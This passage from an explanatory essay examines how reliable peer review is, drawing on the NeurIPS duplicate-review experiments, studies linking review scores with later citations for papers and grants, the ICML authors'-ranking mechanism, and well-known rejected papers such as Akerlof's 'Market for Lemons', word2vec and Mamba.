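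This rate depends only on the reliability of the average score and the share selected. The calculation is the same as for two committees, except that latent quality replaces one committee's scores. The correlation between average scores and latent quality is the square root of the scores' reliability, so a reliability of 0.58 means a correlation of 0.76. The table gives the error rates for a single NeurIPS reviewer, a NeurIPS committee and a committee that reaches the usual threshold for good reliability.

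| Reliability | Top 50% selected | Top 22.7% | Top 10% | Top 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (one reviewer) | 32% | 52% | 65% | 78% |
| 0.58 (NeurIPS committee) | 22% | 37% | 48% | 59% |
| 0.75 ("good") | 17% | 28% | 36% | 45% |

At the 2021 acceptance rate, about 37% of accepted papers would be mistakes in this sense. A second committee rejected a larger share of them, half, because it makes mistakes too, and two noisy lists differ more from each other than either does from the correct list.

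Bartoš and Martinková estimate an error rate of 40% for the NIH, which selected 18% of applications and used an average of 2.79 reviewers for each. They estimate that about 9% of the rejected applications should have been selected. Across the grant programs they compared, error rates ranged from 18% in a program that funded about half of its proposals to 75% in one that funded only 5% and used two reviewers per proposal. Much of this range came from differences in selectivity, and the largest gap between programs shrank from 58 percentage points to 30 when they were compared at equal selection rates.

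Arbuzov and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation of a conference. When reviewers' scores were twice as noisy as today's, 55% of deserving papers got in at an acceptance rate of 25%, 41% at a rate of 10%, and 33% at a rate of 5%.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally serious, although most involve papers near the cutoff. Confusing the 200th-best paper with the 210th does very little harm to science. Under the bell curve with a reliability of 0.58, a paper two standard deviations above average in quality (roughly the top 2%) still has an 88% chance of getting in.

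If the scores are not fully valid, the calculated error rate of 37% is a lower bound. Suppose a quarter of the variance that all reviewers share reflects how fashionable a paper's topic is instead of its quality. The error rate would then be 44%, but the duplicate reviews would not reveal the increase, because the two NeurIPS committees would agree exactly as often as before.

### If papers have no single quality

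All these models assume that each paper has one underlying quality, or at least belongs to one class, such as "certain rejection". Under the bell-curve model, a paper's quality is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of reviewers drawn from the same pool. That average always exists, but it measures merit only if the reviewers are trying to measure the same thing.

The 2016 reviews contain some signs that a few numbers don't capture what reviewers think. After the reviews were in, Shah and colleagues asked reviewers to rank the papers they had read. In 55 cases, a reviewer had scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower overall. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper with a supposedly fatal flaw above one without. Shah and colleagues suggest that either these reviewers were careless or the criteria were badly inadequate. But such cases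 were rare, and reviewers' rankings matched their median scores about 90% of the time. Most reviewers therefore seem to order papers along something like a single scale, though different reviewers may use different scales.

If reviewers value different things in a paper, the observed inconsistency and arbitrariness are still correct, because they are calculated only from decisions. The error rate loses its meaning, because it compares those decisions with a ranking that depends on who is in the reviewer pool. If 60% of reviewers cared mainly about theory and 40% about experiments, a conference that recruited the opposite mix would have a different "true" top 23% for the same papers. Adding reviewers from either pool would make the scores more reliable but wouldn't show which pool was right.

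The models also discard information that an area chair might want. Scores of 9, 9 and 3 have the same average as three scores of 7. If quality is a single thing, the two papers are probably about equally good, and the first just got noisier reviews. But if readers want different things from a paper, most readers may love the first and some may never use it, while everyone would find the second merely good.

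## Whether review scores predict later influence

A paper with scores of 9, 9 and 3 may have deserved more attention than one with three 7s, and this is easier to judge after other researchers have had time to use both. Several groups have compared papers' review scores with their *citations*, the number of later papers that refer to each one.

### NeurIPS papers seven years later

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, to look up the 414 papers accepted in 2014. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers by title and contact author, and found 680 of them. Because a few papers receive most citations, they added one to each paper's citation count and took the logarithm. On this scale, going from 9 to 99 citations counts as much as going from 99 to 999.

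| Papers | What reviewers gave | Correlation with citations (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality score | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Answer to the impact question | 0.16 ± 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| 680 rejected | Quality score | 0.22 ± 0.04 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score (the overall score from 1 to 10, corrected for reviewer harshness) had no detectable relationship with citations. Reviewers' answers about whether a paper might have a major impact predicted citations slightly better.

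The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence, which wasn't intended as a judgment of the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that a clear paper makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. The two committees' average confidence in the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, so confidence depends partly on the paper. Popular topics could also explain this pattern, since more reviewers know them well and more researchers write papers that might cite them.

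Of the 680 rejected papers, 427 had appeared in other venues, 177 were only on the preprint server arXiv, and 76 were online without any venue. Nine conferences and journals that Cortes and Lawrence consider top-tier had published 246 of the 680. AAAI, an AI conference with a deadline six days after the NeurIPS decisions, published 72, and later NeurIPS meetings published 15. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

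Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Others now repeat this as an established fact. For example, Georgantas (2026) calls review "reliable at rejecting weak work but poor at ranking strong work" in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*.

### Whether reviewers are worse at judging strong papers

The first half of that conclusion gives reviewers too much credit. If scores and log citations follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means 57% of the rejected papers with above-average scores also got above-average citations, compared with 50% from guessing. A correlation of 0.05 gives 52%.

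The contrast between accepted and rejected papers is also partly an effect of range restriction. Suppose the relationship between scores and citations is the same for all submissions, with a correlation of ρ. In a group whose scores have *u* times the standard deviation of all scores, the correlation is

correlation in the group = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

If NeurIPS had simply accepted the top 25% of papers by score, *u* would be 0.73 for rejected papers and 0.49 for accepted ones, because the accepted papers would have more similar scores. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. Reviewers equally good at judging strong and weak papers would therefore still have looked worse on the accepted ones. The measured correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is lower than 0.15, but with samples of this size, chance would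 produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

A larger sample gave almost exactly the correlation this calculation predicts. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 between average review scores and log citations per month for 4,920 papers accepted at ICLR. The correlation was between 0.12 and 0.19 in every year from 2018 to 2023. The sample left out papers with no citations, and in 2023 the relationship disappeared in some fields. Still, the near-zero result from NeurIPS was probably somewhat low by chance.

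Area chairs may have lowered the correlation further. An accepted paper with poor scores usually got in because an area chair saw something the reviewers had missed or undervalued. If area chairs are often right, the lowest-scoring accepted papers will be better than their scores suggest.

Range restriction also makes the comparison between quality scores and confidence unfair. NeurIPS selected papers mainly by quality score, which narrowed the range of those scores among accepted papers. Confidence kept more of its range because it wasn't used for selection, so it had a better chance of predicting later influence.

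The scores are also noisy. By the same formula, the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores would fall to about 0.31 among the papers that one committee accepted. Scores that predict another committee's scores this poorly can't be expected to predict seven years of citations well.

The rejection of the highly cited paper is consistent with this. If the correlation among all submissions was 0.29, each of the three most cited papers had about a 40% chance of rejection, even if acceptance itself brings no extra citations. Reviewers were therefore likely to reject at least one of them. The 2014 data show that reviewers predict citations weakly, but don't establish that they predict them less well for strong papers than for weak ones.

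### Grant scores and later output

Grant review offers a stronger test, because funders keep records of many more decisions. In a 2015 paper, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 research grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008, each with a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100. Li and Agha left out unfunded applications because funding itself helps researchers publish, so including them would have made the reviewers look more perceptive than they were.

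Li and Agha tested whether good scores predict success only because reviewers favor famous applicants. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. After these adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. Without any adjustments, the drop in citations was 19%, so most of the scores' predictive power did not come from the applicant's record.

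Their results contradict the idea that reviewers can spot only weak work. Scores distinguished best among the most highly rated grants, and grants that scored one standard deviation worse produced 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. But grants with better scores did not produce fewer little-cited papers.

The NIH had also funded a few applications with scores worse than 50, about 1% of the total. Among these, those with worse scores tended to get more citations. NIH staff had presumably chosen them for reasons other than the score, as area chairs sometimes do with papers.

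Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. This cut the standard deviation of the scores nearly in half, from about 10 points to less than 6. Grants with scores of 2 or better still got significantly more citations than the rest, but scores between 3 and 20 were of little use for telling grants apart. Overall, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant had above-median citations and another had below-median citations, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

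The two analyses are compatible. Even in the narrower range, each extra point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations, or about 96 fewer for a 10-point difference. That is a large average difference, given that the average grant in the full dataset had 291 citations. The score still explains little of the variation because citation counts differ so much between grants, with a standard deviation of 574. A funder choosing thousands of grants can therefore benefit from the scores, even though an applicant can reasonably feel that the outcome is weak evidence about one particular project.

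Fang and colleagues point out that part of the relationship may come from changes over time, because recent grants have both better scores and more citations per paper. This affects their own figures more than Li and Agha's, which compare grants from the same year. Two earlier studies, each of a single NIH institute, found no relationship between scores and output. One covered just over 400 grants, too few to reliably detect a correlation as small as the one of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found. The other covered 1,492 grants and should usually have detected it, so the relationship may be stronger in some fields than in others.

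Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, studied an even more selective program. The American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed 2,063 biomedical applications, of which 227 got funding. Among the funded applications, better average scores were associated with more citations, and the best-scoring applications had about twice the average number of citations for their field and year. The median application had 10 reviewers, so its average score was probably much more reliable than an average of three NeurIPS reviewers' scores. This may be why scores still predicted citations among the top 11%.

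Barnett and colleagues also tested whether projects that divide reviewers are high-risk, high-return research. They found no relationship between citations and either the standard deviation or the range of an application's scores. Funded grants with the equivalent of 9, 9 and 3 were cited about as often as those with three 7s. But an application that one reviewer loved and most disliked would not have received funding, so they couldn't test the most divisive proposals.

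### Papers that journals turned down

Studies of journal peer review can follow rejected manuscripts, since authors usually publish them elsewhere. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals accepted 62, and other journals published 757 of the rest.

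According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the 62 papers that three journals accepted got more citations on average than the 757 they rejected. Papers rejected after review also got more than papers that editors turned down without review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers.

That last result is only weak evidence against the journals. They accepted just 62 of the 819 papers that were eventually published, or 7.6%. If they had picked those 62 by lottery, they would have had a one-in-three chance of missing all of the top 14. The result is no evidence that the journals can recognize future hits, but 14 papers are too few to show that they can't.

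Reviewers also had little to do with these rejections, because editors had turned down 12 of the 14 papers without review. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *BMJ*, said such rejections were not necessarily mistakes. A clinical journal might reject an excellent biotechnology study because its readers would have little use for it.

In 2020 David Card and Stefano DellaVigna published a study of submissions to four economics journals. Economists often post drafts before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could count citations to both accepted and rejected papers. Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?* that papers with better recommendations from reviewers were more likely to end up among the 2% most cited. This was not just because publication in a leading journal brings readers, since rejected papers with better reviews also got more citations than other rejected papers.

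Another way to reduce the effect of publication is to compare a rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts got on average 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that later published them. Because each comparison is within a single journal, prestige can't easily explain the gap.

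*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports similar results for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. The journal's own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while papers it rejected that were published elsewhere averaged 13.7. More than half of the rejected manuscripts appeared in journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of a journal's average citations per article), but only 38% of those got more citations than the articles published in the same year by the journal that had rejected them.

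These studies suggest that journals do better than chance at sorting papers by later influence, at least when the range of submissions is wide. They don't separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors' as cleanly as the economics study does.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer but have a reason to overrate them. Asking them to rank several of their own papers avoids this problem, because they can't put every paper first.

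Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested this at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Just after the submission deadline, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions by quality, knowing the rankings would not affect decisions. Authors and reviewers often disagreed. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports that for 42.2% of authors, the paper they ranked last got an initial score at least as high as the paper they ranked first.

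Su and colleagues then counted citations over 16 months. They compared each author's best and worst papers as ranked by the author, by the final review scores and by the initial review scores, separately for accepted and rejected papers. The table shows average citations.

| How they ordered an author's papers | Accepted: best | Accepted: worst | Rejected: best | Rejected: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
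| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Initial review score | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Papers that their authors ranked first got about twice as many citations as those ranked last. Only the authors' rankings produced statistically significant differences, and Su and colleagues conclude that these rankings predict citations better than review scores do.

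For accepted papers, that conclusion depends heavily on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first but which had a lower final score than their other submissions. With only 280 authors in the comparison, one author's ranking of this paper adds 3.5 citations to the average for authors' favorites, and the paper adds the same amount to the average for the papers reviewers liked least. Without it, the gap between best and worst would be roughly 10 to 11 citations whether authors or reviewers ranked the papers. The 75th percentile, which one extreme paper barely affects, is also the same for both rankings, at 21 citations for the best papers and 15 for the worst.

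The evidence for rejected papers is better. Among these, authors' favorite papers got six more citations than their least favorite ones, while final review scores were associated with a difference of less than one citation. This is the reverse of the NeurIPS pattern, where scores predicted citations better for rejected papers than for accepted ones. It is another reason to doubt that reviewers are especially good at ranking weak papers.

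Su and colleagues also looked at the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Of these, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, while 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions. ICML had accepted 15. The differences are small, and a paper with several co-authors has more chances to be ranked first by one of them.

Authors can influence the outcome as well as predict it, since they may promote their favorite paper, release better code for it or build on it in later work. Su and colleagues found that the results held after they excluded self-citations and that authors had posted their favorite and least favorite papers online at nearly the same time. They also argue that publicity at the conference can't explain why the favorites were already ahead in the first two months, because new papers take months to write. However, many of the papers had been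 online well before the conference, so authors had time to promote them before then.

ICML began using authors' rankings of their own papers in its 2026 decisions, through the *Isotonic Mechanism*. This method changes the review scores as little as possible (by least squares) to make them match the author's order. If an author ranks paper A above paper B, but reviewers gave A a 5 and B a 6, both scores become 5.5. If the scores already match the author's order, they stay the same.

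Rankings that affect decisions may be less honest than the ones from 2023. For example, a professor might have two papers at a conference that accepts scores of 6 or more, one with a 7.5 and the other, by a graduating student, with a 5.5. An honest ranking would leave the scores unchanged, and only the first paper would be accepted. Ranking the student's paper first would change both scores to 6.5, and both would be accepted. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that authors might do this, and could learn to over several years.

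ICML reduces the temptation by not applying a fixed cutoff to the adjusted scores. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) describes the rankings as a quality control signal that flags papers on which authors and reviewers strongly disagree. About 77% of the papers submitted in 2023 had at least one author with several submissions, so most papers could get this check. But a ranking can't compare papers by authors who share no submissions, and most of the comparisons a conference has to make are of this kind.

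### What citations measure

All these studies treat citations as evidence of a paper's value. Su and colleagues defend this for AI research, where many papers propose methods and a citation often means someone found a method useful. But citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. An excellent paper in a field of 50 researchers may never get as many citations as an ordinary one in a field of 5,000. Li and Agha largely avoided this problem by comparing grants within the same panel, and Su and colleagues did so by comparing papers by the same author. The NeurIPS and ICLR correlations cover papers on all topics, so they may be low partly because reviewers didn't predict which topics would become popular.

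Acceptance itself may also add citations. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes that measuring this boost would require a conference to accept some papers at random. The duplicate-review experiments could have included such a trial. In 2014, for example, the chairs accepted all 43 papers on which the committees disagreed. They could instead have flipped a coin for each one and later compared the citations of the accepted and rejected papers, though with so few papers the estimate would have been rough.

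Studying accepted papers separately doesn't completely remove the boost. High-scoring papers are more likely to become talks, and ICLR publishes its reviews, so readers may choose papers by their scores. The ICLR correlation of 0.148 could therefore overstate how well reviewers predict influence.

Citations also measure influence rather than correctness. A reviewer who correctly gives a low score to a popular paper with a flawed experiment will look like a poor judge in any study based on citations. NeurIPS asked about impact separately from quality in 2014 partly because a technically strong paper may inspire little further work. The weak correlation between review scores and citations is therefore evidence about whether reviewers can predict influence. It is almost no evidence about whether they can recognize sound work, for which the planted-error studies are a better guide.

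Influence has more than one meaning. Many of science's most cited papers describe widely used methods, and scientists often say that their most cited work is not their best. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) instead estimates disruptiveness, or how far a paper changed the direction of later research, from the citation network. For ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, review scores had essentially no correlation with this measure. Of the rejected papers, 10.3% were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones.

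That result could mean that reviewers don't recognize disruptive work, or that they value other things more. It could also mean that the measure is mostly noise, especially for recent papers that few researchers have had time to cite.

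## Influential work that reviewers rejected

Long before anyone calculated disruptiveness from citations, scientists were collecting stories of great papers that journals had rejected. Some of these stories include the reviewers' reasons, which citation counts don't show.

One of the best-known rejected papers is "The Market for Lemons", by the economist George Akerlof. It describes markets where sellers know more than buyers, such as the used car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average value, and trade can collapse. The paper earned Akerlof a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics.

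Three journals rejected Akerlof's “The Market for ‘Lemons’” before the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* accepted it, as he recalls in *Writing the “The Market for ‘Lemons’”* (2003). The editor of the *American Economic Review* replied that the journal did not publish papers on such trivial subjects, and *The Review of Economic Studies* gave the same reason. Two referees for the *Journal of Political Economy* argued that the paper was wrong. They said that farmers sort eggs into grades and sell them without trouble, and that if Akerlof were right, nobody could trade anything and "economics would be different".

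The egg example doesn't refute Akerlof's argument, which is about goods whose quality buyers can't easily see. Grading works when someone can check the quality and buyers trust the grade. Akerlof also never claimed that all trade would stop.

### Nobel-winning discoveries

In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched the autobiographies, lectures and interviews of Nobel laureates in the sciences. Twenty-four laureates described resistance from editors or referees to work that later won the prize. The table sorts some of the objections.

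| Work | Objection | Type of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Superfluid helium-3 (Lee, Osheroff and Richardson) | The system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting" | Wrong about correctness |
| Scanning tunneling microscope (Binnig and Rohrer) | "Not interesting enough" | Wrong about importance |
| Lasers based on molecular vibrations (Polanyi) | No scientific interest | Wrong about importance |
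| A faster form of magnetic resonance (Ernst) | Not original enough | Wrong about importance |
| Early theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect (Laughlin) | Contained mistakes | Right about a flaw |
| Antibody response (Burnet) | Too little experimental evidence | Right about a gap |
| Separating proteins with an electric field (Tiselius) | Too "physical" for a biochemistry journal | Fit |

Campanario considers some of these objections justified. A referee found real errors in Laughlin's early manuscript, as journals ask referees to do. Burnet collected more data before publishing.

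Other referees were wrong but had good reasons for doubt. Baruch Blumberg linked a protein found in blood to viral hepatitis, and referees rejected a paper on the link because it proposed yet another "candidate virus". Researchers had already announced many causes of hepatitis.

Some reviewers objected to a paper's wording. Thomas Cech discovered that RNA, a molecule related to DNA, can act as an enzyme, which biologists had thought only proteins could do. All three referees of a paper he co-wrote for *Nature* strongly criticized terms such as "catalysis". Those terms described the discovery itself, so the referees were partly disputing whether it was correct.

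The stated reason for the most famous rejection on Campanario's list was a backlog of letters. In June 1937 Hans Krebs sent *Nature* a letter about the citric acid cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy. The University of Cambridge's *Hans Adolf Krebs* reports, as part of the evidence, that minced pigeon breast lasted three times as long when Krebs and William Johnson added a salt of citric acid. *Nature* returned the letter after five days, saying it had enough letters for seven or eight weeks and offering to keep this one until the backlog cleared. Krebs sent it to the Dutch journal *Enzymologia*, which published it within two months. An anonymous writer in *Nature* later called the rejection a mistake, but the editors had not criticized the science.

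According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Time to Learn New Things*, the *American Economic Review* rejected an influential paper by Robert Lucas as too technical, at a time when economists used much less mathematics than they do now.

### Three cases from machine learning

Word2vec represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Its inventor, Tomas Mikolov, found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In an interview with Delft University of Technology, Mikolov recalls submitting the first word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), to the first ICLR, in 2013. One reviewer complained that the model ignored word order, and another wanted the paper to cite certain other work more extensively. ICLR rejected the paper for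 the main conference but accepted it as a workshop poster.

The complaint about word order was true, but the reviewer gave it too much weight. Mikolov had deliberately kept the model simple, and an ordinary desktop computer could train it on hundreds of millions of words in a few hours.

Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* lists 67 submissions, of which 23 (34%) got into the main conference and 32 into the workshop. Mikolov remembers ICLR accepting about 70% of submissions that year, which would make its rejection of word2vec more embarrassing. Counting workshop papers raises the acceptance rate to 82%, but word2vec was one of those papers, so by that count ICLR accepted it.

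Mikolov then wrote a second paper with several extensions, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, and NeurIPS accepted it. In NeurIPS's public reviews, one reviewer called it "a good paper" and praised its clarity. It won the conference's Test of Time Award ten years later, according to The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023*. Reviewers of the first paper also couldn't have known how Google would release the software. Mikolov says the paper went unnoticed for six months, until Google published the code and interest soared.

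Knowledge distillation trains a small model to imitate a large model or a group of models. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean submitted a paper about it to NeurIPS in 2014, and the conference rejected it. According to Dean, as reported in Blockchain News' *AI Model Distillation*, reviewers thought the work was unlikely to have significant impact. The review form's question about impact, reproduced in *The NeurIPS Experiment* (2022), offered only two answers. A paper could "potentially have a major impact", or it was "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". That year's two committees agreed so little on this question that a different committee might have chosen the other answer.

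Reviewers could reasonably call *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) "incremental". Its abstract credits Rich Caruana and others with showing that one model can absorb the knowledge of several. The NeurIPS conference that rejected it accepted *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, a paper Caruana co-wrote, in which shallow networks (those with few layers) learned to mimic deeper ones. A reviewer of that paper called its contribution significant. The mistake made by the distillation paper's reviewers was therefore to underestimate how much a refinement of an existing idea would matter.

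Mamba is an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models, and can process long texts with less computation. ICLR rejected the Mamba paper in 2024. A pseudonymous forum user, river, summarizes the public reviews in *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*. Reviewers objected that the paper didn't compare Mamba with H3, an earlier model that had inspired it, and left out a standard test for long sequences called Long Range Arena. The authors added the comparison with H3, and Mamba performed better, but ICLR rejected the paper. It later appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling.

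The reviewers were right that the comparison with H3 was missing. Their request for the standard test is more debatable, because Mamba had already handled much longer sequences than that test contains.

### What a list of rejections can prove

All these cases are on the list because the work later succeeded. Campanario counted 24 laureates with such stories, out of more than 500 people who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine by then. The true number is probably higher, because many laureates never wrote about their rejections. Campanario warns that the sample was not systematic and that the results don't generalize to all laureates.

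Gans and Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, asked more than 140 leading economists whether journals had rejected their work. Over 60% replied, and most of those had been rejected, in many cases frequently. Paul Krugman estimated that journals rejected 60% of his papers on the first try. He said referees told him of his work at the time that "it's obvious, it's wrong, and anyway they said it years ago".

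These answers show that even eminent authors have papers rejected. But good journals reject most of what they receive, so the answers don't show that journals treat important papers badly. Economists with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

Such lists also leave out the many papers that deserved rejection, which makes reviewers look worse than they are. But they miss any mistake that no later success revealed, as when an author abandoned a good paper after one harsh review and nobody else had the same idea.

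Some rejected papers may also have become classics because their authors improved them. When readers raised this point about *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, a blog post about the economists' survey, Nielsen replied that few papers could go "from unpublishable to Nobel-worthy because of referee reports". Rosalyn Yalow and Solomon Berson did change the content of their paper on insulin before the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* would print it, but Polanyi published the same text in another journal. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that conferences should have a track for critiques, cites a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best paper award at ICLR in 2025. The winning paper's senior author said that its key contributions had not changed significantly.

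### How many classics a good reviewer rejects

Even a fairly accurate review process will reject some classics. Suppose a field gets 100,000 submissions a year, of which 100 will become classics. If reviewers accept 80% of the future classics and 20% of the ordinary papers, they will still reject 20 future classics a year.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Future classics | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary papers | 19,980 | 79,920 |

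The reviewers reject 20 classics a year, or 200 in a decade, enough for a list much longer than Campanario's. Yet only about one in 4,000 of their rejections is the mistake of turning down a classic. A lottery with the same acceptance rate would reject 80 classics a year. Someone who collected 24 stories of rejected classics couldn't tell from them whether reviewers or a lottery had made the decisions.

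The same reviewers would have to accept nearly half of all submissions to reject only 5 classics instead of 20, assuming that their scores for ordinary papers and for classics each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

Because classics are rare, a reviewer who wrote "unlikely to have much impact" about every paper would be right 99.9% of the time and still miss every classic. The share of predictions a reviewer gets right is therefore a poor measure of whether they can recognize important work.

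### Whether reviewers penalize novelty

More worryingly, reviewers' mistakes may fall mainly on unusual work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise.

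The random assignment makes the finding about expertise fairly convincing, since the same proposal went to reviewers whose expertise was closer to or further from its subject. The finding about novelty is less convincing because the researchers couldn't assign novelty at random. The most novel proposals may also have been less feasible, in which case lower scores could have been reasonable.

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured the novelty of research articles from 2001 by whether they cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited in the long run. But their citation counts varied more, they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact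 factors.

The papers may have appeared in journals with lower impact factors because leading journals had rejected them, or because their authors had never tried leading journals. Since novel work is slow to gather citations, studies that count citations soon after publication, such as the 16-month study of ICML papers, will underrate it and may make reviewers who dislike it look perceptive.

Evidence that reviewers penalize disruptive work is weaker at ICLR, where rejected papers were only slightly more likely than accepted ones to be highly disruptive. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* also examined 280 papers that ICLR had rejected once and accepted in a later year. Their median disruptiveness was 0.758, compared with 0.759 for papers it had never rejected. If reviewers strongly disliked disruptive work, the difference would probably have been larger. But papers that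 connect separate topics tended to get lower scores than their later disruptiveness would justify, so reviewers may penalize only some kinds of unusual work.

Grant reviewers might penalize novelty more than journal reviewers do, because they judge a project before it has any results. An unusual paper can at least include evidence that its idea worked.

### Trying again elsewhere

Nearly all of these researchers had another way to reach readers. Akerlof published in a fourth journal and Krebs in *Enzymologia*. Word2vec and distillation appeared in workshops and as *preprints*, which authors post online without waiting for a journal or conference. Other researchers persuaded the journal or conference that had rejected them to reconsider. *Nature* published Paul Lauterbur's paper on magnetic resonance imaging after he protested, and ICLR reversed its rejection of Adam, now a standard algorithm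 for training neural networks.

Resubmitting a rejected paper works best when different reviewers make different mistakes. If every journal independently accepts 80% of future classics, only 0.8% remain unpublished after three tries. Suppose instead that every journal accepts the same three-quarters of the classics, but the rest are on unfashionable topics and each journal independently accepts only 20% of those. A single journal still accepts 80% overall, but 12.8% of the classics remain unpublished after three tries. Akerlof ran into a shared error of this kind when two journals in a row called his subject trivial. Cortes and Lawrence had the danger of shared errors in mind when they defended some inconsistency between committees.

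Rejection can delay a paper for years even if it is eventually published. Akerlof first submitted "The Market for 'Lemons'" in 1967, and it was published in 1970. Campanario mentions a chemistry article that the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published in 1957, 25 years after its first submission.

Many rejected papers never appear in another venue. *Catalyst Papers* reports that 71% of 24,900 papers rejected by ICLR disappeared from the scholarly record. In the data behind *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that writes reviews with a language model, 23% of 10,253 rejected papers later appeared in other venues. The researchers who traced papers rejected by NeurIPS in 2014 found more than half of them online, but they searched seven years later, while many of the ICLR papers are recent. Searches can also miss papers whose titles have changed, and some authors may have dropped a paper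 because the reviewers were right.

Researchers have less recourse when a grant application is rejected than when a paper is. They can apply to another funder, but they can't post a preprint of experiments that nobody paid for. If reviewers do penalize novelty, the harm is likely to be greatest in funding, because work that was never done leaves no manuscript to rediscover.

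## Attempts to make review more reliable

The most direct way to make fewer such mistakes is to ask more reviewers. How much this helps depends on the kind of errors they make. Suppose each reviewer's error has one part that all of a paper's reviewers share, with variance S, and another part of their own, with variance E. The expected squared error of the average of J reviewers is then

squared error = S + E/J

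Doubling the number of reviewers halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

Two versions of this formula fit the 2014 NeurIPS results, where the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. Both give a squared error of 0.76 for three reviewers. In the first version, all error is independent, so S is 0 and E is 2.28. In the second, S is 0.34 and E is 1.27. These values are in line with the earlier estimate of how much agreement within a committee disappears when the reviewers change. The table also gives the arbitrariness that the bell-curve model predicts at an acceptance rate of 22.7%.

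| Reviewers | Independent error only: squared error | Arbitrariness | With shared error: squared error | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 51% | 0.76 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 41% | 0.55 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.19 | 31% | 0.45 | 43% |
| No limit | 0 | 0% | 0.34 | 39% |

The error that committee members share in this example differs from one committee to the next, so a second committee can reveal it. An error shared by a whole field, or by several copies of one AI model, would never show up as disagreement.

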